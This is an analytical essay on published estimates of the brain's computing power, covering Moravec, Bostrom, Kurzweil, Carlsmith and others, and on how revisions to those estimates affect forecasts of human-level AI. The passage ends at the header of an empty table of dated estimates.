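# Number creep in estimates of the brain's computing power, and how to read their error bars in AI timeline arguments

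## What it means to give the brain a number of operations per second

A brain-equivalent estimate is the number of operations per second that a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Researchers have published such estimates since the 1970s, mostly to forecast when machines might reach human-level intelligence. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28. The best-known forecasters to rely on them are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, later consulted more than 30 experts and re-examined the reasoning behind these estimates for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy,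 now Coefficient Giving.

### Units and scales

An operation is a step from inputs to an output that an analyst treats as basic. The choice of step is easy for a computer because engineers built the steps in. An instruction is one command to a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory, and MIPS stands for a million instructions per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Careless writers confuse FLOP, an amount of work, with FLOP/s, a rate, which is like confusing kilometres with kilometres per hour.

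MIPS is the older unit, and it is imprecise. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience modeller, complained in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the count depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design, but he accepted the unit because estimates for the brain were unlikely to be better than order-of-magnitude guesses. Moravec answered that he used MIPS as a convenient common notation, and that the test suites behind his numbers usually agreed to within a factor of two. Carlsmith similarly counts each of Moravec's calculations as about one FLOP. For scale, he put a V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, at 10^14 FLOP/s, and the $1 billion supercomputer Fugaku at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

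An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^15 is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, larger than 10^12. The published range spans sixteen orders of magnitude, too many to read on an ordinary axis. If 10^28 were one metre up the page, 10^17 would be a hundredth of a billionth of a metre up, less than the width of an atom. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 10^12 to 10^13 takes as much room as the step from 10^27 to 10^28. It also turns steady doubling into a straight line, which is easy to extend, but it makes large errors look small. On the charts in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), each major division is a thousandfold increase, so an error by a factor of thirty covers half a division.

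### The crossing-lines forecast

The classic forecast is a chart with years on the horizontal axis and the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys on the vertical axis. The data points rise over time, and a horizontal line marks the brain's estimated computing power. The forecaster extends the upward trend until it meets that line and reads off the year.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, by scaling up from the retina. He also plotted how much computing power $1,000 could buy from 1900 onwards. By his reckoning, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that pace, $1,000 of computer would match his estimate for the brain in the 2020s.

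The date when computers match human performance depends on the budget for the machine as much as on the brain. Moravec thought the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the power of a human mind, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he didn't expect anyone to spend tens of millions of dollars to imitate a human when humans were so plentiful, so he based his date on cheaper machines. A toy model he posted in the peer commentary shows the effect of budget. It assumes that a 100-MIPS workstation costs $100,000 a year, that the price of computing halves every year, and that full human performance takes 10^8 MIPS. The workstation is a million times too slow, which is about twenty doublings, so a machine at that price reaches human performance in year 20. If each researcher has $10 million a year for a machine instead,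 that happens in year 14.

### A budget for a computer, and how to arrive at one

Brain cells exchange electrical pulses and chemicals rather than performing floating-point operations. Some of what they do may amount to addition, but much of it has no obvious counterpart in arithmetic. We can count events in the tissue, but we have to choose which ones. Each second, a brain opens and closes many more ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane) than it sends pulses across synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), and Carlsmith points out that anyone who counts one and leaves out the other should explain why. Moravec was blunter about counting neural switching, writing in his reply to Sandberg that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

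The figure estimates how much computing power would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does. It is not a measurement of brain tissue. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge over a river when the only bridge the builder knows of there is steel. She can estimate how many bricks would do the work of that much steel, and may conclude that 100,000 are enough. That estimate is useful to her, but it doesn't mean that the steel bridge contains 100,000 bricks. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge "equals" has no answer until she says what she wants to find out.

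The same problem arises with machines that people understand completely. A V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s, but simulating every transistor in it would take far more, so anyone who treated the transistor as the basic unit would badly overestimate the chip's computing power. The estimate depends heavily on the level of detail being simulated. Moravec was open about the level he chose. His 100 million MIPS comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that would reproduce what a thousand neurons do together.

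Carlsmith sorts the ways of arriving at a budget into four methods:

- The *mechanistic method* asks what it would take to model the brain's own machinery closely enough to reproduce its performance. In the companion summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith takes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 pulses per second through each, and 1 to 100 FLOP per pulse, which multiplies out to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.
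- The *functional method* takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, at least roughly, counts the program's operations and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec's retina figure is of this kind.
- The *limit method* starts from energy. Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so a brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.
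- The *communication method* estimates how fast the brain moves information around and asks how much arithmetic goes with that much traffic in a computer. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* supplies such a traffic estimate, 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 "traversed edges per second", a measure that engineers devised for supercomputers.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle to cap the number of bits the brain can erase per second. This becomes a cap on FLOP/s only if every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and one FLOP can stand in for such a step. Carlsmith finds both assumptions plausible, but neither follows from Landauer's principle.

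### Enough, and the least that would do

If one of these methods works, it shows that a certain budget is enough, but not that it is the smallest that would do. Carlsmith is careful to claim only that the budget is enough. To argue this for 10^17 FLOP/s, one has to describe a single program that would do the brain's work within that budget, even if it wastes computation by copying features of the brain that turn out not to matter. Arguing that 10^17 FLOP/s is the minimum would mean ruling out every program that needs less computation, including those nobody has thought of yet.

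Even the claim that a given number of operations per second is enough to match a whole brain is hard to establish. Nobody has run a program that does this, so the author has to judge which details of the tissue can be safely left out. If one of those details matters, the number is too low.

It is an open question how far the minimum computing power needed to do the brain's tasks falls below an amount that is merely sufficient. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells with little energy, and could never start the design afresh, which gives some reason to think engineers could do the same tasks with less. But Paul Christiano, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to do at least some tasks in close to the most efficient way possible, using most of its resources. If he is right, the two amounts are close together for a budget that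 has to cover every human task. Carlsmith did not investigate this question.

One author can say that 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough and another that 10^14 would be enough, and both can be right. They contradict each other only if the first also means that nothing smaller would do. Authors sometimes confuse a sufficient amount with the minimum. Moravec, for example, rates a brain by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic it, but his evidence is the number of instructions that existing robot-vision programs used, which can show at most how much is enough.

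### What the figure leaves out

A computer needs memory and bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between its parts) as well as operations per second, because even a fast processor sits idle if it cannot store the data it needs or fetch it in time. Carlsmith assumes that both are adequate, and warns that his figures therefore do not show which actual computers would match a brain. For example, a V100 chip has the 10^14 FLOP/s that Moravec asked for, give or take the difference in units, but holds only about 3 × 10^10 bytes. If each of the brain's synapses stores roughly one byte, it would take 3,000 to 30,000 such chips to store the data for all of them. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had this problem with his brain simulation, which needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. He did not have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy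 at every time step.

Running compute is the FLOP/s a finished system needs to operate, while training compute is the total FLOP used to make it. A machine-learning system learns by running repeatedly on examples, so training takes far more FLOP than any single use. ResNet-152, an image classifier, takes about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played some five million games against itself during training. Moravec anticipated this division in 1998, when he imagined big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, that would do the learning once and pass the results on to every machine sold.

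A brain-equivalent estimate is a figure for the compute needed to run a system. Estimating training compute from it also requires an assumption about how much learning is necessary. A commenter on the LessWrong post *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* suggests multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by the length of a human upbringing, about a billion seconds (31 years). At 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Studies of neurons will not confirm the assumption that a billion seconds of learning is the right amount.

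The oldest objection to the crossing-lines forecast is that software, rather than hardware, may limit progress in AI. Robin Hanson, then at Berkeley, wrote in the peer commentary on Moravec that many AI researchers had chosen problems where they believed the bottleneck was how much their programs knew. If they were right, progress on those problems had no particular reason to follow the speed of computers. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given enormous machines overnight, but held that under the conditions of the day computer power set the pace. Moravec's view makes the crossing date a forecast of AI, whereas Hanson's implies only that inadequate hardware can no longer explain a lack of progress after that date.

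### Number creep

Number creep, which is not an established term, occurs when successive estimates of the same quantity keep moving in one direction, up or down. On the forecaster's chart, it shifts the horizontal line for the brain while the computing power of machines is still rising towards it. Upward creep delays the date when the two are predicted to meet, and if the brain's figure rose as fast as the machines improved, that date would never get any closer.

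Estimates that answer different questions are not estimates of the "same quantity". In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPS for emulating a brain at three levels of detail, as AI Impacts records. Those figures span seven orders of magnitude because a more detailed emulation takes more computation to run. An author who moves from copying neurons to copying their chemistry will likewise publish a bigger number without revising the earlier one, and so may an author who moves from the compute needed to run a system to the compute needed to train it.

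Creep means movement in one direction, so scatter doesn't count. If four authors publish 10^14, 10^17, 10^13 and 10^16 in that order, their estimates differ by up to four orders of magnitude but show no creep. A short run of estimates can seem to creep by chance. Two unequal estimates always move up or down, and three in random order will steadily rise or steadily fall one time in three. With five, the chance drops to one in sixty. These odds assume that the authors work independently, but many in this field multiply a synapse count by a firing rate. As Carlsmith observes, if the basic approach is wrong, none of their figures is a good guide.

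## How Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil revised their own figures

A change in one author's estimate is better evidence of creep than a difference between two authors, because an author who revises a number is usually answering the same question both times. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil each revisited their estimates of the brain's computing power several times over the decades. Moravec's figure rose by a factor of a hundred, and Kurzweil's headline figure fell by slightly more than a factor of a hundred. Bostrom kept his original range and added a higher number.

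### Moravec's first figure

Moravec came to the question through robot vision. In the early 1970s he was programming a PDP-10, a mainframe that carried out about a million instructions per second, to judge depth from pairs of images. As he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), it was far too slow to do even that in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs. To estimate the shortfall, Moravec compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits. He got about 10^12 operations per second and first wrote this up in 1974.

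Moravec showed his working two years later in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He measured a machine's power by the number of different states it could reach in a given time, so a device with N equally likely next states and a switching time of t seconds has a power of log2(N)/t bits per second. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond. That gives 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 4 × 10^13 bits per second. The same measure gave at most 10^7 bits per second for the PDP-10. Moravec rounded the ratio of about four million to a million, and a million machines each running a million instructions per second give 10^12 instructions per second.

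The raw switching count was thus forty times the 10^12 that begins his series. If we counted each switch as one operation, the series would start at 4 × 10^13, drop to 10^13 in 1988 and then rise to 10^14. The series rises steadily only if the first estimate is converted into PDP-10 instructions.

Moravec also made an estimate from vision in the same essay. A simple operation such as filtering a 256-by-256 image took the PDP-10 at least ten seconds, so a million-point image would take about 160. He supposed that the visual system processes ten images a second, each with a million points, and applies a thousand such operations to each. It would then perform 10,000 operations a second, which is 1.6 million times the PDP-10's rate of one every 160 seconds. He divided this by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and ended up with roughly 100,000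 PDP-10s for vision alone.

### The retina calculation

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the estimate more carefully for his book *Mind Children* (1988). This time he used the functional method, starting from the retina, the well-understood sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that its edge and motion detection took a billion operations per second, which he equated with a Cray 2 supercomputer. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave him 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain, or ten thousand Crays.

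Moravec set out the sum in full in the paper he wrote in 1997 and published in 1998:

1. About a million fibres leave the retina, each with a signal about differences of light in one patch of the image. That makes a million edge or motion detections per image.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so each image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
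4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina, so matching it takes 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The first three steps had hardly changed in twenty years. Moravec used a million fibres and ten images a second in 1976, and his PDP-10 timings from that year work out to about 150 instructions per image point, compared with 100 in 1997. He estimated the retina's total at a billion operations per second in both 1988 and 1997.

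The tenfold rise from 10^13 to 10^14 came entirely from the last step, where Moravec replaced the number of neurons with the volume of tissue. His reason, given in 2004, was that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He cited no new measurement of the retina.

It is hard to say how much the new rule changed the estimate. Going from 10^9 for the retina to 10^13 for the brain requires multiplying by 10,000. But in the 1998 paper Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a factor of only 1,000. Scaling by those counts would give 10^12, the same as in 1974, so by that measure switching to volume raised the estimate by a factor of 100. The volume ratio is also rough. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000,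 the retina's area would have to be about a third of a square centimetre.

Moravec thought computer chess supported the result. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed Moravec equated with 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he had no separate measure of that efficiency. His 1988 figure would have implied an efficiency of about a third, which doesn't seem implausible for the best player in the world. The chess comparison therefore can't show whether to scale by neurons or by volume.

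### Sandberg's correction and its direction

In his comments on the paper, Sandberg doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain. The retina is highly optimised and has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may have much more computing power. He also objected to comparing the two by volume, because their tissues differ in structure, and returned to counting neurons. He put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina at 10^8, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's 10^8 MIPS "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small."

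This is backwards. Moravec had multiplied by 100,000, so multiplying by 1,000 to 10,000 instead lowers the estimate to between 10^6 and 10^7 MIPS. If Sandberg's ratio is right, Moravec's estimate was 10 to 100 times too large. Moravec did not point this out in his reply.

Sandberg's own estimate is higher than Moravec's by a factor of 100. He grouped the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons, which he took to be around 10^8 columns, and assumed that each connects to about 1% of the others, giving 10^14 links. With 100 pulses a second along each link and one instruction per pulse, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS. This result is very sensitive to rounding because the number of links depends on the square of the number of columns. Dividing 30 billion by 100 gives 3 × 10^8 columns, and using that instead of 10^8 would have made the total nine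 times larger.

Moravec defended his use of volume with an argument about evolution. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution could produce either. He therefore expected brains to maximize useful computation per unit of volume rather than per cell. He suggested that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each.

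I find no flaw in the reasoning about costs, but the argument 

works only if the retina and the rest of the brain get the same amount of computation out of a given volume, and Moravec admitted that they may not. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into average nerve tissue. In that case 10^14 is too high. On the other hand, the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, which may have left room for better designs there, and in that case 10^14 is too low. He agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. He also dismissed counting neural switching events as a way to measure computation, although that was how he had arrived at his own first estimate.

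### Moravec's dates

As Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, his target dates moved from the 1980s to the 2020s. The table combines his writings of the time with his account in the preface to his book *Robot*, which he posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998).

| Written | Brain figure (operations per second) | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million worth of small processors | about 1986 |
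| 1978 | 10^12 | crash programme costing billions of dollars | in as little as ten years |
| Updates of the 1978 article | 10^12 | multimillion-dollar computer | in twenty years |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s |

Most of the delay came from the falling budget. In 1976 Moravec asked for 10^12 operations per second for a million dollars, or 10^6 per dollar. In 1998 he asked for 10^14 for $1,000, or 10^11 per dollar, which is 100,000 times as much. The cheaper machine accounts for a factor of 1,000 and the higher brain figure for a factor of 100. He lowered the budget because the money never came. He recalled that by the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would fund AI on the scale of the Apollo programme, and that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed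 unlikely. In 1976 he was also optimistic about prices, expecting computing to become a hundred times cheaper within five years although his own chart showed a tenfold fall every five years.

In the preface, Moravec described the tenfold increase in his estimate between the two books as "a slight rise in the estimated difficulty," partly offset by faster growth in computer power.

Moravec's later accounts of his 1988 forecast don't quite match what he had written. In *Mind Children* he forecast the two machines in the table, one for $10 million in 2010 and one for $1,000 in 2030, if the rate of improvement continued. In the 1998 preface he remembered forecasting a $10,000 personal computer in forty years, which would be 2028, and in 2004 he remembered the date as about 2020 or 2030. The accounts are closer than they look, because the original figures imply a tenfold fall in price every five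 years, and so a $10,000 machine in about 2025.

### Bostrom's range and the Blue Brain postscript

Bostrom gave a range from the start. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which he wrote in 1997 and extended with postscripts until 2008, he calculated the upper end from the brain's connections:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

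He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second, treating each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems highly redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He considered adding a factor of ten for the fine timing of signals within neurons, but decided against it because his other inputs already looked too high. The extra factor would have delayed his upper date by only three to five years.

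Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 as the lower end of his range. He saw no reason to think that the retina is more redundant than the cortex, and expected the opposite, since edge detection is a simple task that evolution has probably optimised more thoroughly than higher thought. If so, scaling up from the retina overstates the computing power needed to match the cortex.

The thousandfold gap between the two figures comes mostly from different assumptions about the programmers' skill. The upper figure, 10^17, applies if they simulate every neuron individually, and the lower, 10^14, applies if they have the efficient programs for thousand-neuron groups that Moravec had in mind. Bostrom warned that unless programmers could develop these programs without first building a whole brain, they might learn to write them only after building a human-equivalent AI. If they learned that late, the first such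 AI would need computing power closer to the upper figure.

Bostrom estimated dates by starting from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and assuming that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months. The best machines would then reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to machines that powerful.

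Hardware reached Bostrom's lower estimate on schedule. In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second and noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He kept his lower estimate and cited a second functional estimate, from the early stages of hearing, that agreed with it.

In the same postscript, Bostrom calculated a much larger figure of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second for simulating a whole brain down to the ion channels. He scaled it up from the Blue Brain project, which IBM and the Swiss university EPFL had launched that May to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in real time at that level of detail. The project's computer performed 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so his figure implies about a million columns, or 10^10 neurons. With the 10^11 neurons he had used in 1997, the same multiplication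 gives about 2 × 10^20.

Bostrom's figure rose from 10^17 in 1997 to 2 × 10^19 in 2005, a hundredfold or two-hundredfold increase depending on the rounding, but he had not changed his mind about what the brain needs. He pointed out that his original estimate assumed a cruder simulation of each neuron, and he regarded the new number as another upper bound, which the project would confirm if it succeeded.

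His final postscript, from March 2008, clarifies his forecast but gives no new figure for the brain. He had opened the paper by promising to outline the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. In the postscript, he explained that he had never meant to deny there was also a case against it, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

### Kurzweil's figures

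In his early estimates, Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a personal "neural computer" to match it in about 20 years, in 2012, so the essay dates from around 1992. He used the same number in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about 20 years. The same figure appears in the first of the four books below.

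| Book | Calculations per second | What the figure refers to | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 2 × 10^16 | 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations a second per connection | human-level AI by 2029 |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | 10^16 | matching the brain's general performance | $1,000 machine around 2020, Turing test by 2029, Singularity in 2045 |
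| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | up to 10^19 | uploading a particular person's mind | technology available by 2040 |
| *How to Create a Mind* (2012) | 10^14 | matching human performance, using his model of the neocortex | human-level AI by 2029 |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | 10^14 | emulating human intelligence | human-level AI by 2029, Singularity in 2045 |

Kurzweil's headline figure for matching the brain's performance fell by a factor of 200, but his own account implies that his best estimate had not changed and that he had only dropped a safety margin. In a self-interview on the "About the Author" page of the website for his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*, he wrote that he had already derived approximately 10^14 in 2005, and had used a range of 10^14 to 10^16 "to be conservative." He derived 10^14 again in 2012.

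Other readers had taken the top of Kurzweil's range as his estimate. In 2009 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published a comparison that used 10^16 as the "Kurzweil" level of human-equivalent processing power, because it understood him to want to simulate the brain neuron by neuron. The institute also averaged the exponents of Moravec's two book figures to get 10^13.5, treating them as the ends of a range even though the later figure was a revision of the earlier one.

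Kurzweil has since dated the lower figure even earlier. According to Live Forever Club's notes on *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he recalls arguing in a 1993 debate with his mentor Marvin Minsky that it would take about 10^14 calculations per second "to begin to emulate human intelligence." That is hard to reconcile with the 2 × 10^16 in his essay from around 1992, unless beginning to emulate intelligence takes much less computation than matching the brain's full capacity. The essay is better evidence of what he believed at the time than a memory three decades later.

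Kurzweil changed his method along with his number. His older figure counts calculations for every connection between neurons. In 2012 he described the neocortex, where he thinks most human thinking takes place, as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers. Dividing 10^14 calculations per second among them gives each about 330,000 per second. These recognisers, like Moravec's thousand-neuron groups, could be imitated by a program without copying every cell inside them, so the lower figure fits a coarser level of detail.

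His memory estimates fell too. Around 1992 he put the storage needed at 10^14 analogue values, one for each synapse. He lowered this to 10^13 bits by 2005 and to 20 billion bytes (1.6 × 10^11 bits) by 2012, about a sixtieth of the 2005 figure.

Moravec had raised his estimate to 10^14 and Kurzweil had lowered his to the same figure, but they did not reach it independently. Kurzweil cited Moravec's 10^14 in support of his own estimate, and Bostrom had used it for the lower end of his range. If the retina is a poor guide to the rest of the brain, all three estimates lose some of their support.

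Kurzweil lowered his estimates of the brain's computing power without moving his dates for human-level AI earlier. In 2012 he expected personal computers to reach 10^14 calculations per second well before 2020, but he kept 2029 as the year when AI would match human intelligence because the machines would still need the right software and an education. His 2045 date depends even less directly on his estimate for the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it from the growth of hardware and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that the world was still on schedule.

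## Whether estimates across authors have risen or fallen over time

Moravec's figure rose and Kurzweil's fell, so their revisions don't show whether estimates across the field have risen or fallen. Fifteen dated estimates, from 1989 to 2025, allow a rough test for number creep. They climb steeply after 2000 and then drop back. Most of this rise and fall disappears when we compare only authors who worked at the same level of detail.

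### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sets out eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain, from whole brain modules down to quantum states. Sandberg and Bostrom use "emulation" to mean copying the brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour, which may need far more computation than a program that only performs the same tasks. To estimate the computation for each level, they multiplied the number of things the program must track, the operations needed to update each one, and the updates per second.

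| Level | What the program tracks | Inputs | Published FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections between 10^8 groups | 10^13 × 1 × 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections between 10^11 neurons | 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 100 substances in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^25 |

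A compartment is a short stretch of a nerve cell with its own voltage, and the metabolome is the set of small molecules that the cell's chemistry uses and produces. AI Impacts reports that the workshop's participants thought the last three levels in this table were the most plausible. The full scale continues to 10^27 for the states of protein complexes and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules.

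Sandberg and Bostrom called their own counts debatable, and their estimate for the spiking network seems to contain an error. Its inputs multiply to 10^19, but the published figure is 10^18, which would be correct if updating a connection took one operation instead of ten.

### Counting pulses at synapses

The same report ends with a survey of earlier estimates, most of which multiply the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and the pulses per second. Robert Freitas (1996), who writes on nanotechnology, used 10^10 neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 pulses per second, and got 10^14 bits per second. The computer scientist Alan Dix (2005) used ten times as many synapses and ten times the pulse rate, and got 10^16 operations. Malickas (1996) used 10^11 neurons, 100 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 100 to 1,000 pulses per second, and got 10^15 to 10^18.

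Sandberg and Bostrom's own 10^18 is at the top of this group because their program updates every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a pulse arrives. If it updated each connection only when a pulse arrived, ten times a second, the same 10^15 connections would need 10^16 operations a second, at one operation per update.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had done that lower sum two decades earlier, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He then checked it against the brain's energy supply, assuming that about 10 of the brain's 25 watts go to useful computation. A pulse travels along an insulated nerve fibre in jumps of about a millimetre, and each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so 10 watts is enough for 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he needed the typical distance between synapses, which textbooks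 did not give. He reasoned that people recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which is enough time for the signal to cross at most 100 synapses in a row while travelling about 100 millimetres, so he counted one synapse per jump.

The energy check cuts Merkle's synapse-based estimate by a factor of five. It is useful because it doesn't depend on how many synapses there are. But it only limits how many pulses a brain can send, and a computer may need more than one operation to reproduce what a pulse does. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per pulse for this reason. His median for the type of brain model he thinks fits the evidence best is about 10^15 FLOP per second.

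Calculations like these are easy to get wrong. For an undated estimate by Seitz, the 2008 survey lists 50 to 200 billion neurons, 20,000 synapses per neuron and 40 pulses a second, with a total of 2 × 10^12. That total is 50 billion times 40, which leaves out the synapses. Including them gives at least 4 × 10^16, or half that if two neurons share each synapse.

### Scaling up from a task

Merkle also made an estimate from the retina. He estimated that it performs 10^10 additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure, because he assumed that the retina repeats each calculation 100 times a second rather than ten. He estimated that the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, which gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain. He noted that this agreed well with Moravec, whose figure in 1988 was 10^13. The agreement is partly luck, because Merkle's higher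 figure for the retina is offset by the generally smaller multiplier he used to scale up to the brain.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler compared narrow AI tasks with similar tasks in the brain, using AI systems in place of robot-vision programs. According to AI Impacts, he concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

This method depends on how well the two tasks match. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), had already argued that they match poorly in vision, where programs were beginning to beat people at naming objects in pictures. Dettmers could not name some of the plants outside his window, but he could tell how old they were, how fast they grew and how much water they needed. If a program only supplies names, its operation count covers a small part of what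 the visual system does. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing, but he still takes them as weak evidence that his own range isn't much too low.

### Going inside the neuron

Two estimates in the 2008 survey are based on computing elements far smaller than synapses. The philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) argued that the brain's computing elements might include its individual protein molecules, and reached 10^23 operations per second. The physicist Jack Tuszynski (2006) based his estimate on microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. He treated their building blocks as bits that switch within nanoseconds, and reached 10^28.

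The range in the AI Impacts (2015) overview has Tuszynski's figure at the top, and its bottom matches the low end of Merkle's retina estimate. AI Impacts reproduced the survey without reviewing its entries, and said some did not look credible even on the surface.

Dettmers included computation in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its signals. By 2013 researchers had good evidence that dendrites, which modellers had treated as passive cables, produce their own electrical spikes and that these matter for information processing. He therefore modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, the kind of program that classifies images by passing filters over them. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, does almost all the computing in his model. His total was 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which he called a lower bound because it omits proteins, genes and the brain's non-neuronal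 cells.

Dettmers's estimate is so large because of his convolutional model. He assumed 10 trillion synapses and 200 pulses a second, which would give 2 × 10^15 by Kurzweil's method. The convolutional model multiplies this by about 540,000. A reply to his essay, *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, disputes the derivation, and in December 2025 its author added a note saying they were more confident than ever in that part of the argument.

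The brain's energy use is another reason to doubt the figure of 10^21 operations a second. At 20 watts, the brain would have 2 × 10^-20 joules for each operation, which is about seven times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit and 1/250,000 of the energy Merkle estimated for moving one pulse a millimetre. In an online comment, tim_dettmers wrote that the brain computes many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer we will ever be able to design, so he may not find this implausible. But a computer could also need 10^21 operations because convolution is an inefficient way to imitate a dendrite, in which case a better program would need fewer.

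In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues counted the operations needed to run two fairly simple models. In one, neurons add up incoming pulses and fire at a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with ion channels, and its synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. They concluded that simulating a human brain this way would take a large cluster, but nothing beyond xAI's Colossus, which can in theory perform over 10^20 FLOP/s at low precision. Neither model can form new memories, and the team warns that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

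### The estimates in order of date

The table uses one row per publication, and leaves out the later revisions by Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil.

| Year | Author | Operations per second | Method | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
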